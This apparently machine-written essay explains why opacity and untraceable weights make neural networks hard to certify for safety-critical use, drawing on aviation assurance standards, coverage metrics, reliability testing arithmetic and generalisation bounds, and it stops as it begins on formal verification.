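# Opacity, complexity and component traceability in the safety certification of machine learning

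## What safety certification asks for, and what a trained model is

Safety certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or an accredited body, that a product meets stated safety requirements. Aircraft need it before they carry passengers, and trains, medical devices and some industrial machinery go through comparable procedures. These procedures were developed for products that people designed part by part, first mechanical systems, then electronics, then software in which a programmer wrote every instruction for a reason. In machine learning, a computer instead adjusts a large set of numbers until the component's outputs fit a collection of examples, and those numbers take the place of written instructions. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) reviewed 217 papers on the problem and concluded that no method yet existed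 for a third party to give written assurance that such a component conforms to its requirements.

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a camera system that finds the runway as an aircraft comes in to land. The camera sends images to a processor, a model works out where the runway is, and the pilot or autopilot acts on the result. An assessor will ask four questions. What must the system do, and in what weather, light and range of distances (its operational design domain)? Which part of the design does each of those things? What shows that it works? Where did the parts come from, including the processor, the software libraries and the pictures of runways? The manufacturer can usually answer these questions about a conventional program from its own documents, but the second may have no answer for a trained model.

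### From hazard to code

The conventional chain starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers go through the aircraft's functions one at a time and work out what harm could follow if each one stopped or gave wrong results. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for large aeroplanes, describes the procedure. Engineers do this early and consider what a function is for, not how it will be built, so a function gets no easier treatment because a neural network performs it. Losing the runway camera might be minor on a clear day when the pilot is flying by eye, but a wrong runway position sent straight to the autopilot close to the ground could kill everyone on board.

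Each class of harm has a maximum permitted frequency and a letter that sets how much evidence the developers must produce. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes the first and last letters, and Visure Solutions, a software vendor, describes those in between.

| Level | Class of failure | Typical effect | Ceiling, average probability per flight hour |
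|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some extra work for the crew | about 10⁻³ (for reference only) |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | none |

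The figure of one in a billion comes from a fairly rough calculation. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts with a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divides the goal among them, which allows each a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

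For hardware, engineers can use these ceilings to calculate how often a failure is allowed to occur. Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures at once, one of which can go unnoticed. If the hidden failure is present one time in a thousand, then by the FAA's worked figures the other is allowed to occur about once in a million flight hours, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. The FAA also expects designers to assume that any single element will fail, whatever its probability, and to show that no such failure is catastrophic.

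*AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), the report of an industry project whose members included Airbus, Boeing and the FAA, describes how engineers assign assurance levels and develop the system. The hazard assessment determines each function's level. That level and the backups in the architecture then determine the levels of the hardware and software items that carry out the function. Engineers write requirements for the system, refine them into requirements for each item, then design the item, build it and test it against those requirements. They follow the standards DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware.

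At every step, developers record links in both directions, which engineers call requirement traceability. An assessor follows the links down to check that every requirement has code and a test, and back up to check that every line of code has a requirement behind it. Structural coverage is a second check for code that no requirement calls for. Testers measure how much of the code and its decision logic the requirement-based tests exercised, and they must account for anything the tests never reached. At level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. According to Redman and colleagues, this combination of tests and readable structure is the basis for claiming that the software does what its developers intended and nothing else.

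### Why software gets a level and no failure rate

An engineer can measure how often pumps wear out by observing enough of them. Software does not wear out, but a programming mistake is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain inputs arrive. *Software Safety Arguments*, a paper on how to structure evidence about software, says that failure rates are difficult to prove for software because its failures are systematic in this way.

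Testing cannot easily avoid the problem. To be 95% confident, from testing alone, that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours of realistic operation without failure (−ln 0.05 ÷ 10⁻⁹). That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing of integrated or complex systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests.

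Aviation therefore grades the development work instead. The FAA calls this development assurance: planned and systematic actions which show, to an adequate level of confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible harm, the more rigorous the work must be. The safety assessment then contains no number for software. Redman and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the right process for the level gives enough confidence to rule out a design error as a contributor to the hazard. They think the record of conventional software arguably justifies this. *Software Safety Arguments* points to some evidence that software from a process-based approach does not always reach the assurance it should, so the assumption was open to dispute before anyone proposed to put a neural network in a cockpit.

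The other main way to organise the evidence is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer who follows DO-178C produces the prescribed evidence but leaves the argument mostly implicit. NASA researchers later reconstructed that argument in a report published by the FAA. Safety cases can in principle adapt to new techniques faster than fixed guidelines can, according to a report from the research institute SRI. Their weak point, as Redman and colleagues observe, is that industry has no accepted way to show how much confidence a given argument justifies.

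The FAA has tried to state what any such argument must establish, whatever the technology. Its "Overarching Properties" are intent (the specified behaviour is what people want), correctness (the implementation matches the specification under foreseeable conditions) and innocuity (anything in the implementation beyond the specification has no unacceptable effect on safety). These properties fit a trained model as well as a program, but Redman and colleagues judge that each remains just as hard to argue, and Tambon and colleagues add that the scheme is difficult to enforce without a clear checklist.

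### How other industries do it

Other sectors also require more evidence where a failure could do more harm, and they label the levels with their own letters and numbers. Several of these schemes derive from IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. ISO 26262, for example, adapts it to road vehicles.

| Sector | Main standards | Grades, mildest to strictest |
|---|---|---|
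| Cars | ISO 26262 | Automotive safety integrity level A to D |
| Medical software | IEC 62304 | Software safety class A to C |
| Railways | EN 50126, EN 50128, EN 50129 | Safety integrity level, up to 4 |
| Industrial machinery | ISO 13849-1; IEC 62061 | Performance level a to e; safety integrity level 1 to 3 |

The letter grades can confuse anyone who moves between sectors, because A is the strictest in aviation and the least strict in cars and medical software.

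The industries also differ in who checks a system. In railways, an independent assessor examines the system and its safety case. Operators can justify a change by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the new system with a similar one already in service, or by analysing the risk explicitly. Car certification is looser. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from all three transport industries, points out that nobody certifies individual pieces of car equipment. Authorities approve the vehicle type, and manufacturers adopt ISO 26262 voluntarily.

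ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a camera can miss a pedestrian in low sun even when every part is working. Carmakers ran into this problem early, and it matters a great deal for machine learning. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers following it sort driving situations by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them, then try to shrink the group that is both unsafe and unknown. Delseny and colleagues describe how engineers validating automatic emergency braking use field data on the rate of rear-end collisions without the system to calculate how many kilometres of driving they must record. The runway camera has the same problem, since most of its dangerous errors will involve nothing that a maintenance engineer would call a fault.

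### What a trained model is

A neural network, the kind of model that most of the certification literature deals with, consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up along with a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice turns negative totals into zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

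In the runway camera, the first layer would receive the brightness of the pixels and the last might give the coordinates of the runway's corners. Each of these steps is understandable on its own. Networks of the same shape differ only in the values of their weights and biases.

Training sets those values. In supervised learning, the form on which the certification literature concentrates, developers collect examples xᵢ (images) and attach to each the right answer uᵢ (where the runway is). They choose a loss function L, which measures how far the network's answer lies from the right one. An optimisation program then adjusts the weights, together written θ, in small steps to reduce the average loss over the n examples:

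(1/n) Σ L(h_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ)

Here h_θ is the function that the network computes with weights θ. People choose the examples, labels, network shape and loss, but not the individual weights.

Delseny and colleagues give three reasons why a trained model will nearly always differ somewhat from the function its developers wanted. The ideal function may lie outside what a network of that shape can compute (approximation error). The training examples are only a sample, so the function that fits them best may not fit the world best (estimation error). And the optimisation may stop at weights that are adequate but not the best available (optimisation error). All three arise even when everyone has done their job properly, so they fit poorly into a system of assurance that aims to find and correct mistakes.

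Before training, developers divide their data into three parts. They train the model on one, use the second to compare settings, and keep the third for a final test. At the end they freeze the model, which means its weights stop changing. Running the frozen model on new inputs is called inference. The inference model, the version used in flight, is often a copy converted to suit the onboard processor, and it may differ slightly from the trained model.

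Most certification work excludes systems that keep learning in service, and Redman and colleagues expected the first uses in commercial aviation to involve only models that finish learning during development. Freezing a model at that point helps the assessor. A frozen network of this kind is a fixed mathematical function and, apart from hardware effects and details of the arithmetic, returns the same answer to the same image every time. Chance enters earlier, through data sampling and training. The assessor still lacks a reason to expect the right answer on an image that nobody has tried.

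### Three kinds of opacity, and why complexity is something else

People often call such models black boxes, a phrase that covers several different problems. The usual division comes from Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 distinguished opacity caused by secrecy, by lack of expertise, and by the scale and form of the models.

If a supplier withholds its model or data as a trade secret, a contract or a law can require disclosure. If an authority's staff cannot follow the mathematics, the authority can train them or hire others. Neither remedy helps with the last kind of opacity. Redman and colleagues discuss some small aviation networks, built for collision avoidance, with five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons in between. With those neurons in six layers of 50, such a network has about 13,000 weights and biases. An assessor could print them all on a few dozen sheets, understand the arithmetic,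 and still be unable to say which of them make the aircraft turn left. Models that work on images are far larger.

Complexity is different from opacity. The FAA calls a system complex when its operation or the ways it can fail are hard to understand without analytical methods. This definition rests on the assumption that such methods help. A modern flight-control system is very complex, but an engineer with the requirements, the code and a fault tree can trace any given output back to the reason for it. A system is opaque in Burrell's last sense when an engineer who has all the files and tools still cannot do this. A fifty-line program is not complex, but it is opaque to the assessor if the supplier delivers only the compiled file and refuses to discuss it.

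### Two meanings of traceability

Engineers use "traceability" for two largely unrelated records. Requirement traceability links a requirement to the design and code that implement it and the tests that check it. Provenance records where a component came from, who made it, what they made it from, and how it was later changed. When Vidot and colleagues discuss code, they use "traceability" for the link to requirements, but when they discuss data quality, they use it for whether the source is reliable and the data arrived unaltered.

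The two records fail for different reasons. Suppose a manufacturer photographs every runway itself, labels the images in-house, trains its own network and logs each step. Its provenance record is complete, but it still cannot identify the weights that implement the requirement to detect a wet runway at dusk, because training does not build the network one requirement at a time. Now suppose another manufacturer uses a short, well-commented library for decoding images, downloaded years ago from a site that no longer exists. A competent engineer can match every line to a requirement in an afternoon, but nobody can say who wrote the library or whether the copy in the aircraft is the one its author released. Better record-keeping would have prevented the second problem but not the first. A company that adapts someone else's pre-trained model for its runway camera can easily have both.

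## Why requirements cannot be traced into a neural network's weights

Requirements cannot be traced to their implementation in a neural network even when people can specify the task completely. Tambon and colleagues show this with two imaginary developers who each have to produce a program for the sine function, one by writing it by hand and the other by training a network. Both programs must meet the requirement that the output stay between −1 and 1.

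The programmer adds up the first five terms of a standard series:

sin(x) ≈ x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

At x = 6 the program returns 7.029, but the right answer is about −0.28. The programmer steps through the calculation and sees that the five terms are 6, −36, 64.8, −55.5 and 27.8. The last, the ninth-power term, is still large, and it grows quickly with x. The mathematics of the series also limits the error to |x|¹¹/11!, which is about 9 at x = 6 but below 0.01 between −π and π. Since the sine repeats every 2π, the programmer adds a line that shifts every input into that range, and anyone who reads the program can find out why the line is there.

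The other developer trains a small network on examples between −4π and 4π, and it too sometimes returns values beyond 1. The developer can see all the weights but cannot tell from them which ones caused the bad output or how to correct them. Capping every output at 1 would satisfy the requirement as written, but the answer would still be wrong. Retraining with more examples might or might not help.

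Tambon and colleagues admit that they exaggerate the contrast. Because the network takes one number and returns one number, the developer could plot its outputs and see every error in the range, even without being able to explain how the network produces them. Nobody can draw that plot for a network that reads a runway camera, because each input is a whole image.

### A network small enough to read

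An even simpler function shows what happens to the requirements inside the weights. Suppose a component must return the absolute value of x. Two requirements cover it: if x is zero or more, return x; if x is negative, return −x. A network with two hidden units can do this exactly. Writing ReLU(z) for max(0, z):

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

An engineer could trace this network. The requirement for positive numbers belongs to one unit and the requirement for negative numbers to the other. But the trace exists because a person chose the weights with the requirements in mind, and training has no such aim. If all the training examples lie between −10 and 10, the following network fits them just as perfectly:

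2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10

| x | 2·ReLU(x) | −ReLU(x + 10) | Constant | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | −13 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| −3 | 0 | −7 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| −12 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Neither unit now corresponds to a requirement. The unit ReLU(x + 10) and the constant both help produce the answer for positive and negative numbers, and each alone computes something that no requirement specifies. The network also returns 10 for every input below −10, which is not required and cannot be seen from examples in the training range.

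Different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, moves the weights to new positions without changing any output. A layer of n units has n! equivalent arrangements, which is 3,628,800 for ten units. The small collision-avoidance networks with six layers of 50 units have about 8 × 10³⁸⁶. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves every output unchanged. A requirement therefore cannot be assigned to a weight based on its position alone, such as the seventeenth weight in the third layer.

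On its own, this argument is weaker than it seems. A programmer can also reorder the functions in a source file without breaking the traces, because each function keeps its name and purpose. A trace could follow a hidden unit in the same way if the unit had one purpose. The more serious problem is that the units in the second absolute-value network share work, so they have no individual purposes to record in a trace.

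### What the traces were for

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes a trace in ordinary software as typically a comment with a requirement's number, placed above a function. The comment proves nothing by itself, but it makes someone think about why the function is there.

Engineers use these links to check that every requirement has an implementation and that the system contains nothing extra, and to find out how changing one part affects the rest.

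There is some evidence that trace links help programmers. In the workshop volume *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, edited by Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2017), Patrick Mäder describes an experiment in which 71 people did real programming tasks on two existing projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With the links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. Both projects were conventional code, in which a link leads to something a person can read.

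For a trained model, developers can check only in a weaker sense that every requirement has an implementation. A tester can collect pictures of wet runways at dusk, run the network on them and count the errors. This links the requirement to a test, but not to an identifiable piece of the design. The test covers only a sample of such scenes, and Aravantinos and Diehl add that developers cannot expect every test to pass, because people use neural networks for tasks that nobody performs perfectly.

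When requirements cannot be traced to weights, engineers can work out only very crudely what a change affects. Tambon and colleagues describe a study of a Boeing network for steering an aircraft along a taxiway. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. In a flight simulator, only 55.2% of runs met this requirement, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the centreline altogether. The researchers found that clouds, shadows and intersections caused errors, and they raised the success rate to 86% by retraining the network, without needing to know which weights were at fault. An engineer who edits one function in a traced program can limit retesting to whatever depends on it. Retraining, however, can alter every weight, so a run that the old network passed is no longer direct evidence about the new one.

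Assessors cannot use traceability to find extra parts of a neural network. In a conventional program, they can point to a function with no requirement and ask the developer to justify or delete it. In a network, every weight takes part in the calculation and none has its own requirement, so an assessor could only flag all of the weights or none.

Darren Cofer, an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, treats this as the central problem. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) writes that unintended behaviour can occur on inputs between the training examples, after small disturbances to familiar inputs, and near the edge of the operational design domain. His example is another Boeing network, built to avoid collisions, which he and his colleagues examined with a proof tool. The network always turned the aircraft away from an intruder flying in the same direction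 less than 2,750 metres away, as its designers wanted, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

Not all authorities define unintended behaviour so broadly. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the FAA has described it as a model's output for inputs outside its operational design domain. On that definition, a failure to turn away from an oncoming aircraft inside the domain would count as an error in the intended behaviour. The danger to the aircraft is the same under either definition, but a manufacturer using the narrower one could leave such errors out of its argument about unintended behaviour and treat them only as a matter of accuracy.

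### Why structural coverage stops meaning anything

Structural coverage works as a second check for unrequested code because programmers tend to put different behaviours in different branches. A branch that no test has executed may therefore contain an untested behaviour.

The program that runs a neural network is a short loop with hardly any branches. It fetches weights, multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU function. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that training changes values in memory, not the code. Both absolute-value networks above could run on the same loop. The tests x = 3 and x = −3 would execute every line and take both sides of the branch inside ReLU, and both networks would pass, even though one gives wrong outputs for inputs below −10.

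The same thing happens at full scale. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input reached 100% code coverage for most of the systems tested. Some networks use a smooth curve in place of ReLU and have no branches. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) observes that one test of such a network satisfies even the strict criterion that aviation requires only for level A.

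A tester could instead treat each ReLU unit as a branch. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many of these patterns cannot occur. In the first absolute-value network, for example, no input switches on both units. But the patterns that can occur are still far too many to test. The collision-avoidance network has five inputs, and its first layer of 50 units alone can divide the possible inputs into up to 2.4 million regions. Five more layers follow.

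The level A criterion requires only that each condition be able to change its own decision. For one ReLU unit, this takes one test with the unit on and another with it off, so testers who choose this target may reach it with a handful of inputs. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the criterion is intractable for ReLU networks, but strictly, the intractable target is testing every combination of units on and off, which no test campaign could do.

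### Neuron coverage as a substitute

Pei and colleagues proposed something in between. Their measure, neuron coverage, counts the units that at least one test has switched on:

neuron coverage = (units whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test) ÷ (all units)

They reasoned that random tests would rarely produce unusual combinations of features. For instance, if a network has units that respond to noses and to the colour red, ordinary photographs may never test how it responds to a clown's red nose. A single input that executed all the code typically activated fewer than 10% of the units, so the new measure could reveal gaps in testing that code coverage missed.

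Their tool, DeepXplore, takes several networks trained for the same task and a starting image. It changes the image in steps along the gradient (the direction in which a small change has the most effect) until one network disagrees with the others and previously inactive units activate. Disagreement is treated as a sign of error, so people don't have to label every test by hand. Pei and colleagues ran the tool on 15 networks with 132,057 units in total and found thousands of wrong answers. One driving network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, into the guard rail, when the same image was slightly darker. On average, the tests reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs.

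The errors were real, but it is much less clear whether coverage helped find them, because the tool was also searching directly for disagreement. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the search for damaging inputs more likely accounts for the faults that researchers had credited to high coverage.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage improves tests. They took two established attack algorithms, which make small changes to an input until a network gets it wrong, and added a term that rewarded higher coverage. In most of the experiments the tests got worse as coverage rose, with fewer defects detected, less natural-looking inputs and wrong answers clustered in fewer categories. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality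 of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a separate experiment in which Yan and colleagues retrained models on tests generated by a coverage-driven tool and found that the models' quality did not rise along with the coverage.

A simpler objection is that full coverage is too easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs switched on nearly all the units, and it reports finding faulty behaviour after coverage had reached 100%. Similarly, in the faulty absolute-value network, the single test x = 3 switches on both units and scores 100% with a threshold of zero. A stricter measure that also required each unit to be off at least once would force the tester to try a number below −10, which would expose the error. This is a reasonable case for finer criteria, and researchers have proposed many, but they have not settled the matter.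 *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one of the newer ones.

High neuron coverage gives an assessor no good reason to believe that a network is free of unintended behaviour, which is the belief structural coverage was supposed to support. Low coverage may still indicate that the test set is thin.

### Requirements that nobody can finish writing

The absolute-value function can be completely specified in two lines, but the weights of a network that computes it cannot be traced to that specification. Many functions people want from neural networks also have a different problem, which would remain even if the weights were perfectly readable.

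A requirement to detect pedestrians covers people on foot. It should also cover someone in a wheelchair, a child on a parent's shoulders, a person lying in the road and somebody hidden behind a large umbrella. It usually should not cover a person riding a bicycle, but it should cover a person pushing one. Engineers can keep adding clauses like these, but the clauses don't specify what any of these people look like to a camera.

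DO-178C expects developers to refine each requirement until a programmer could write the code from it with no further information. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that this is impossible for the functions where neural networks are worth using. If engineers could break down "detect a pedestrian" into such detailed requirements, they could write the program themselves, but decades of attempts in computer vision gave worse results than training did. A better kind of network would not remove this obstacle, because it lies in the task. Cheng and colleagues say that part of the specification is now implicit in the data. An assessor cannot read a million labelled pictures as a specification and identify what is missing.

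Cofer observes that conventional methods can also perform some aviation functions, and that developers use a network for these only to save memory or computing time. An engineer can then compare the network with the conventional method over the whole range of inputs. This comparison is not possible for pedestrian detection, which has no conventional method that could serve as a reference.

A missing requirement can cause a fatal accident even when untraceable weights play no part. One night in March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software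 labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, it stopped using her earlier movement to predict where she would go. The design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment. Its technical explanation went no further than the choices people had made, or neglected to make, about what the system should expect and how it should handle uncertainty. Investigators could reach these conclusions without examining why the perception model's labels kept changing. A complete set of links from requirements to weights would not have exposed the gap in what the system was designed to expect either, because no requirement covered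 people crossing mid-block.

### The dispute over where a trace should end

Carmakers still have to show an assessor what each safety requirement traces to. In the volume edited by Antoniol and colleagues, Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán ask what "stop for crossing pedestrians" should trace to when the system uses a neural network. They suggest three possible targets: a version of the network that people can interpret, the examples used to train and test it, or a "safety cage" around it, meaning conventional safeguards that limit the harm a bad output can do. In a seminar report edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, Borg added the code that calls the machine-learning library, the network's architecture and the weights. He thought a safety case might need several of these at once.

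Cheng and colleagues proposed linking each neuron to the input features that activate it, so that an assessor could at least see what it responds to. When they tried this on a network that recommends lane changes for a car, they found it only partly achievable, and interpretability researchers are still working on it. A year later, Frederik Diehl, who had co-written that paper, and Aravantinos dismissed the related idea of linking each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. They wrote that software could record such links automatically, but that a reviewer who cannot interpret a neuron learns nothing from a list of the training images that influenced it.

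Requirements can instead be traced to the training examples, which people can inspect, but the links tend to be too coarse. If a car must recognise obstacles in towns, every picture shows a town and gets the same link, so the link does not justify including any particular picture. Even well-chosen examples do not determine what the network will do. Cheng and colleagues checked that their highway data contained no dangerous lane changes, then trained several networks of different sizes on it. They calculated the highest sideways speed that each network could suggest towards a lane with another car in it. Across five networks, this speed ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, and not all of them were guaranteed to meet the safety requirement. Tracing that requirement to faultless data would therefore tell an assessor little about which network to trust.

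Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing what the engineers did instead. Developers arrive at a network by trial and error, so each version should be linked to the previous one, with a measurement showing that it is better. They concede that a developer could hide the failed attempts and present the last version as a lucky first try, and that suppliers may not want to reveal their working methods. The paper includes the anonymous reviews from the safety conference that rejected it in 2019. One reviewer liked the idea of tracing successive versions, but objected that linking requirements to training data gives no confidence that the trained network will meet those requirements. The highway networks support this objection. A development history can show that people worked carefully and help them find the origin of a fault, but it cannot replace an examination of the finished network.

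Cofer proposes dropping the code-level objectives. He calls them irrelevant to machine learning because neither the layers, neurons and weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices that anyone could trace to a specific requirement. He is right about the weights, and about a loop that would run any network equally well. But dropping the objectives also removes the check for unintended behaviour. Cofer would replace it with direct evidence from formal proof, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. In 2023 he considered this feasible for networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, but not for complex networks such as those that process images.

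The authorities have not agreed either on what requirements should be traced to. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants records that let an auditor follow each version of a model back through its training to the raw data. EASA also asks for what it calls learning assurance, which is planned work to show that developers have corrected the errors in the learning process and that the model meets its requirements, including on new inputs. The FAA has objected that a draft industry standard built on similar ideas concentrates on the development process at the expense of the delivered model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

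## What testing, proof and explanation can show about an opaque model

An assessor who cannot trace a requirement into a network's weights can still test the network, try to prove what it will do, or try to explain how it reaches its answers. Testing works on a network of any size, but it cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates required in aviation. Proof gives certainty, but mostly about small networks and narrow claims. Explanation is the only method of the three that addresses opacity directly, but so far it gives the weakest evidence.

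### Counting hours without a failure

The earlier figure of three billion failure-free hours comes from a short calculation that treats the component as a sealed box. Suppose the component fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this chance drops to 5%, a component that bad would probably have failed by now, so testers can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

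n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The rule applies equally to a pump, a program and a neural network. If one trial is an hour of operation, the aviation ceilings require the following:

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Hours without a failure | Time with one unit | Time with 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
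| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

A manufacturer with 100 test units could finish testing in about four months if the worst effect of a failure were "major", but not in any practical amount of time if a failure could destroy the aircraft.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion about conventional programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, testers would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see it fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Their figure differs from the one in the table because their target is ten times stricter and they calculate the average wait for a failure, which is 1/p hours, while the table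 uses 3/p.

They also converted the target into a failure rate per input. A controller that takes ten readings a second processes 360,000 of them on a ten-hour flight, so the probability of failure on each reading can be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. An image classifier that is right 99.9% of the time has an error rate 360 billion times higher. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since one misclassified frame will rarely crash an aircraft and the system can average over several. But consecutive frames are nearly identical and tend to produce the same mistake, which limits the benefit of averaging.

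Testing faster than real time helps with systems that seldom have to act. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that receives one input a day and handles it in a tenth of a second could reach their target in 1.32 years of testing. They saw no similar way to shorten testing for flight controls. Computing power is less of an obstacle now. Three billion hours of a camera taking ten images a second comes to about 10¹⁴ images, which a data centre processing ten million a second would finish in four months. But the test would need 10¹⁴ independent pictures of runways, with the right answer for each. Only a simulator could supply them, and the test would then measure the network's performance on simulated runways.

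The rule holds only if the trials resemble real operation. Suppose one operating hour in a thousand involves snow on the runway, and the network fails once in every hundred such hours. Snow alone then causes 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which uses up the entire allowance for a major failure. A team that tested for 300,000 hours without snow would see none of these failures and would report success, and more snow-free testing would not reveal the problem.

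The count also applies to only one set of weights. If the network fails after 290,000 hours and the developers retrain it, the new network has no test hours. They could leave the fault in and continue testing, but a test plan that allows for one failure needs about 474,000 hours to support the same claim. Conventional software has this problem too, and statisticians have tried to solve it with reliability growth models, which use the record of past repairs to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment with six programs. In the first program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. There is even less reason to trust such a trend for a network, because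 retraining can alter every weight at once.

In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concluded that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Standards do not fully reflect this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety integrity level, even though another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

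### Predicting errors on new inputs from the training results

Labelled examples are expensive, so it would help to work out a network's error rate on new inputs from its training results alone. Learning theorists have produced many formulas for this, known as generalisation bounds. A simple one applies to a single fixed function tested on n random examples. The probability that the function's true error rate exceeds the observed rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

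This does not apply directly to training, which searches through an enormous number of functions and keeps one that fits the examples well. Some functions will fit well by luck, just as somebody in a large enough crowd will toss ten heads in a row. If training can choose among M functions, the probability that luck has misled it about any of them is at most M times as large. Setting M·e^(−2nε²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the bound:

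true error ≤ training error + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

To use it, count the functions. A collision-avoidance network with 13,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, can be any of 2⁴¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰ functions, so ln M is about 288,000. Taking δ as 5%:

| What is being bounded | Examples | Possible excess over the observed error |
|---|---|---|
| Any frozen network, on fresh test data (M = 1) | 10,000 | 1.2 percentage points |
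| Network with 13,000 weights, on its training data | 1 million | 38 percentage points |
| Image network with 138 million weights, on its training data | 1 million | 3,900 percentage points |

The last line is true but useless, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Such a network may still do well when tested on new pictures.

The formula is so loose because it has to cover every function the network could have learned. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) reports that ordinary image networks trained on photographs with randomly assigned labels fitted those labels almost perfectly. A bound that depends only on the network's size has to allow for that outcome even when the labels are sensible. Finer methods take account of the weights that training found. With one of these, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) bounded the error of a small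 network for handwritten digits at about 16%, when its measured error was about 3%. That was an advance in theory, but a manufacturer would still do better to spend its effort on a fresh test set. Both the bound and the test set assume that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, so neither would have revealed the snow.

### Proving a property for every input in a range

Tests cannot establish with certainty how a network behaves on the inputs between them. A verifier is a program that tries to cover every input in a given range. It searches for an input in that range that makes the network's output break a specified condition. If it finds one, the developers have a counterexample they can run. If it proves that no such input exists, the condition holds throughout the range.

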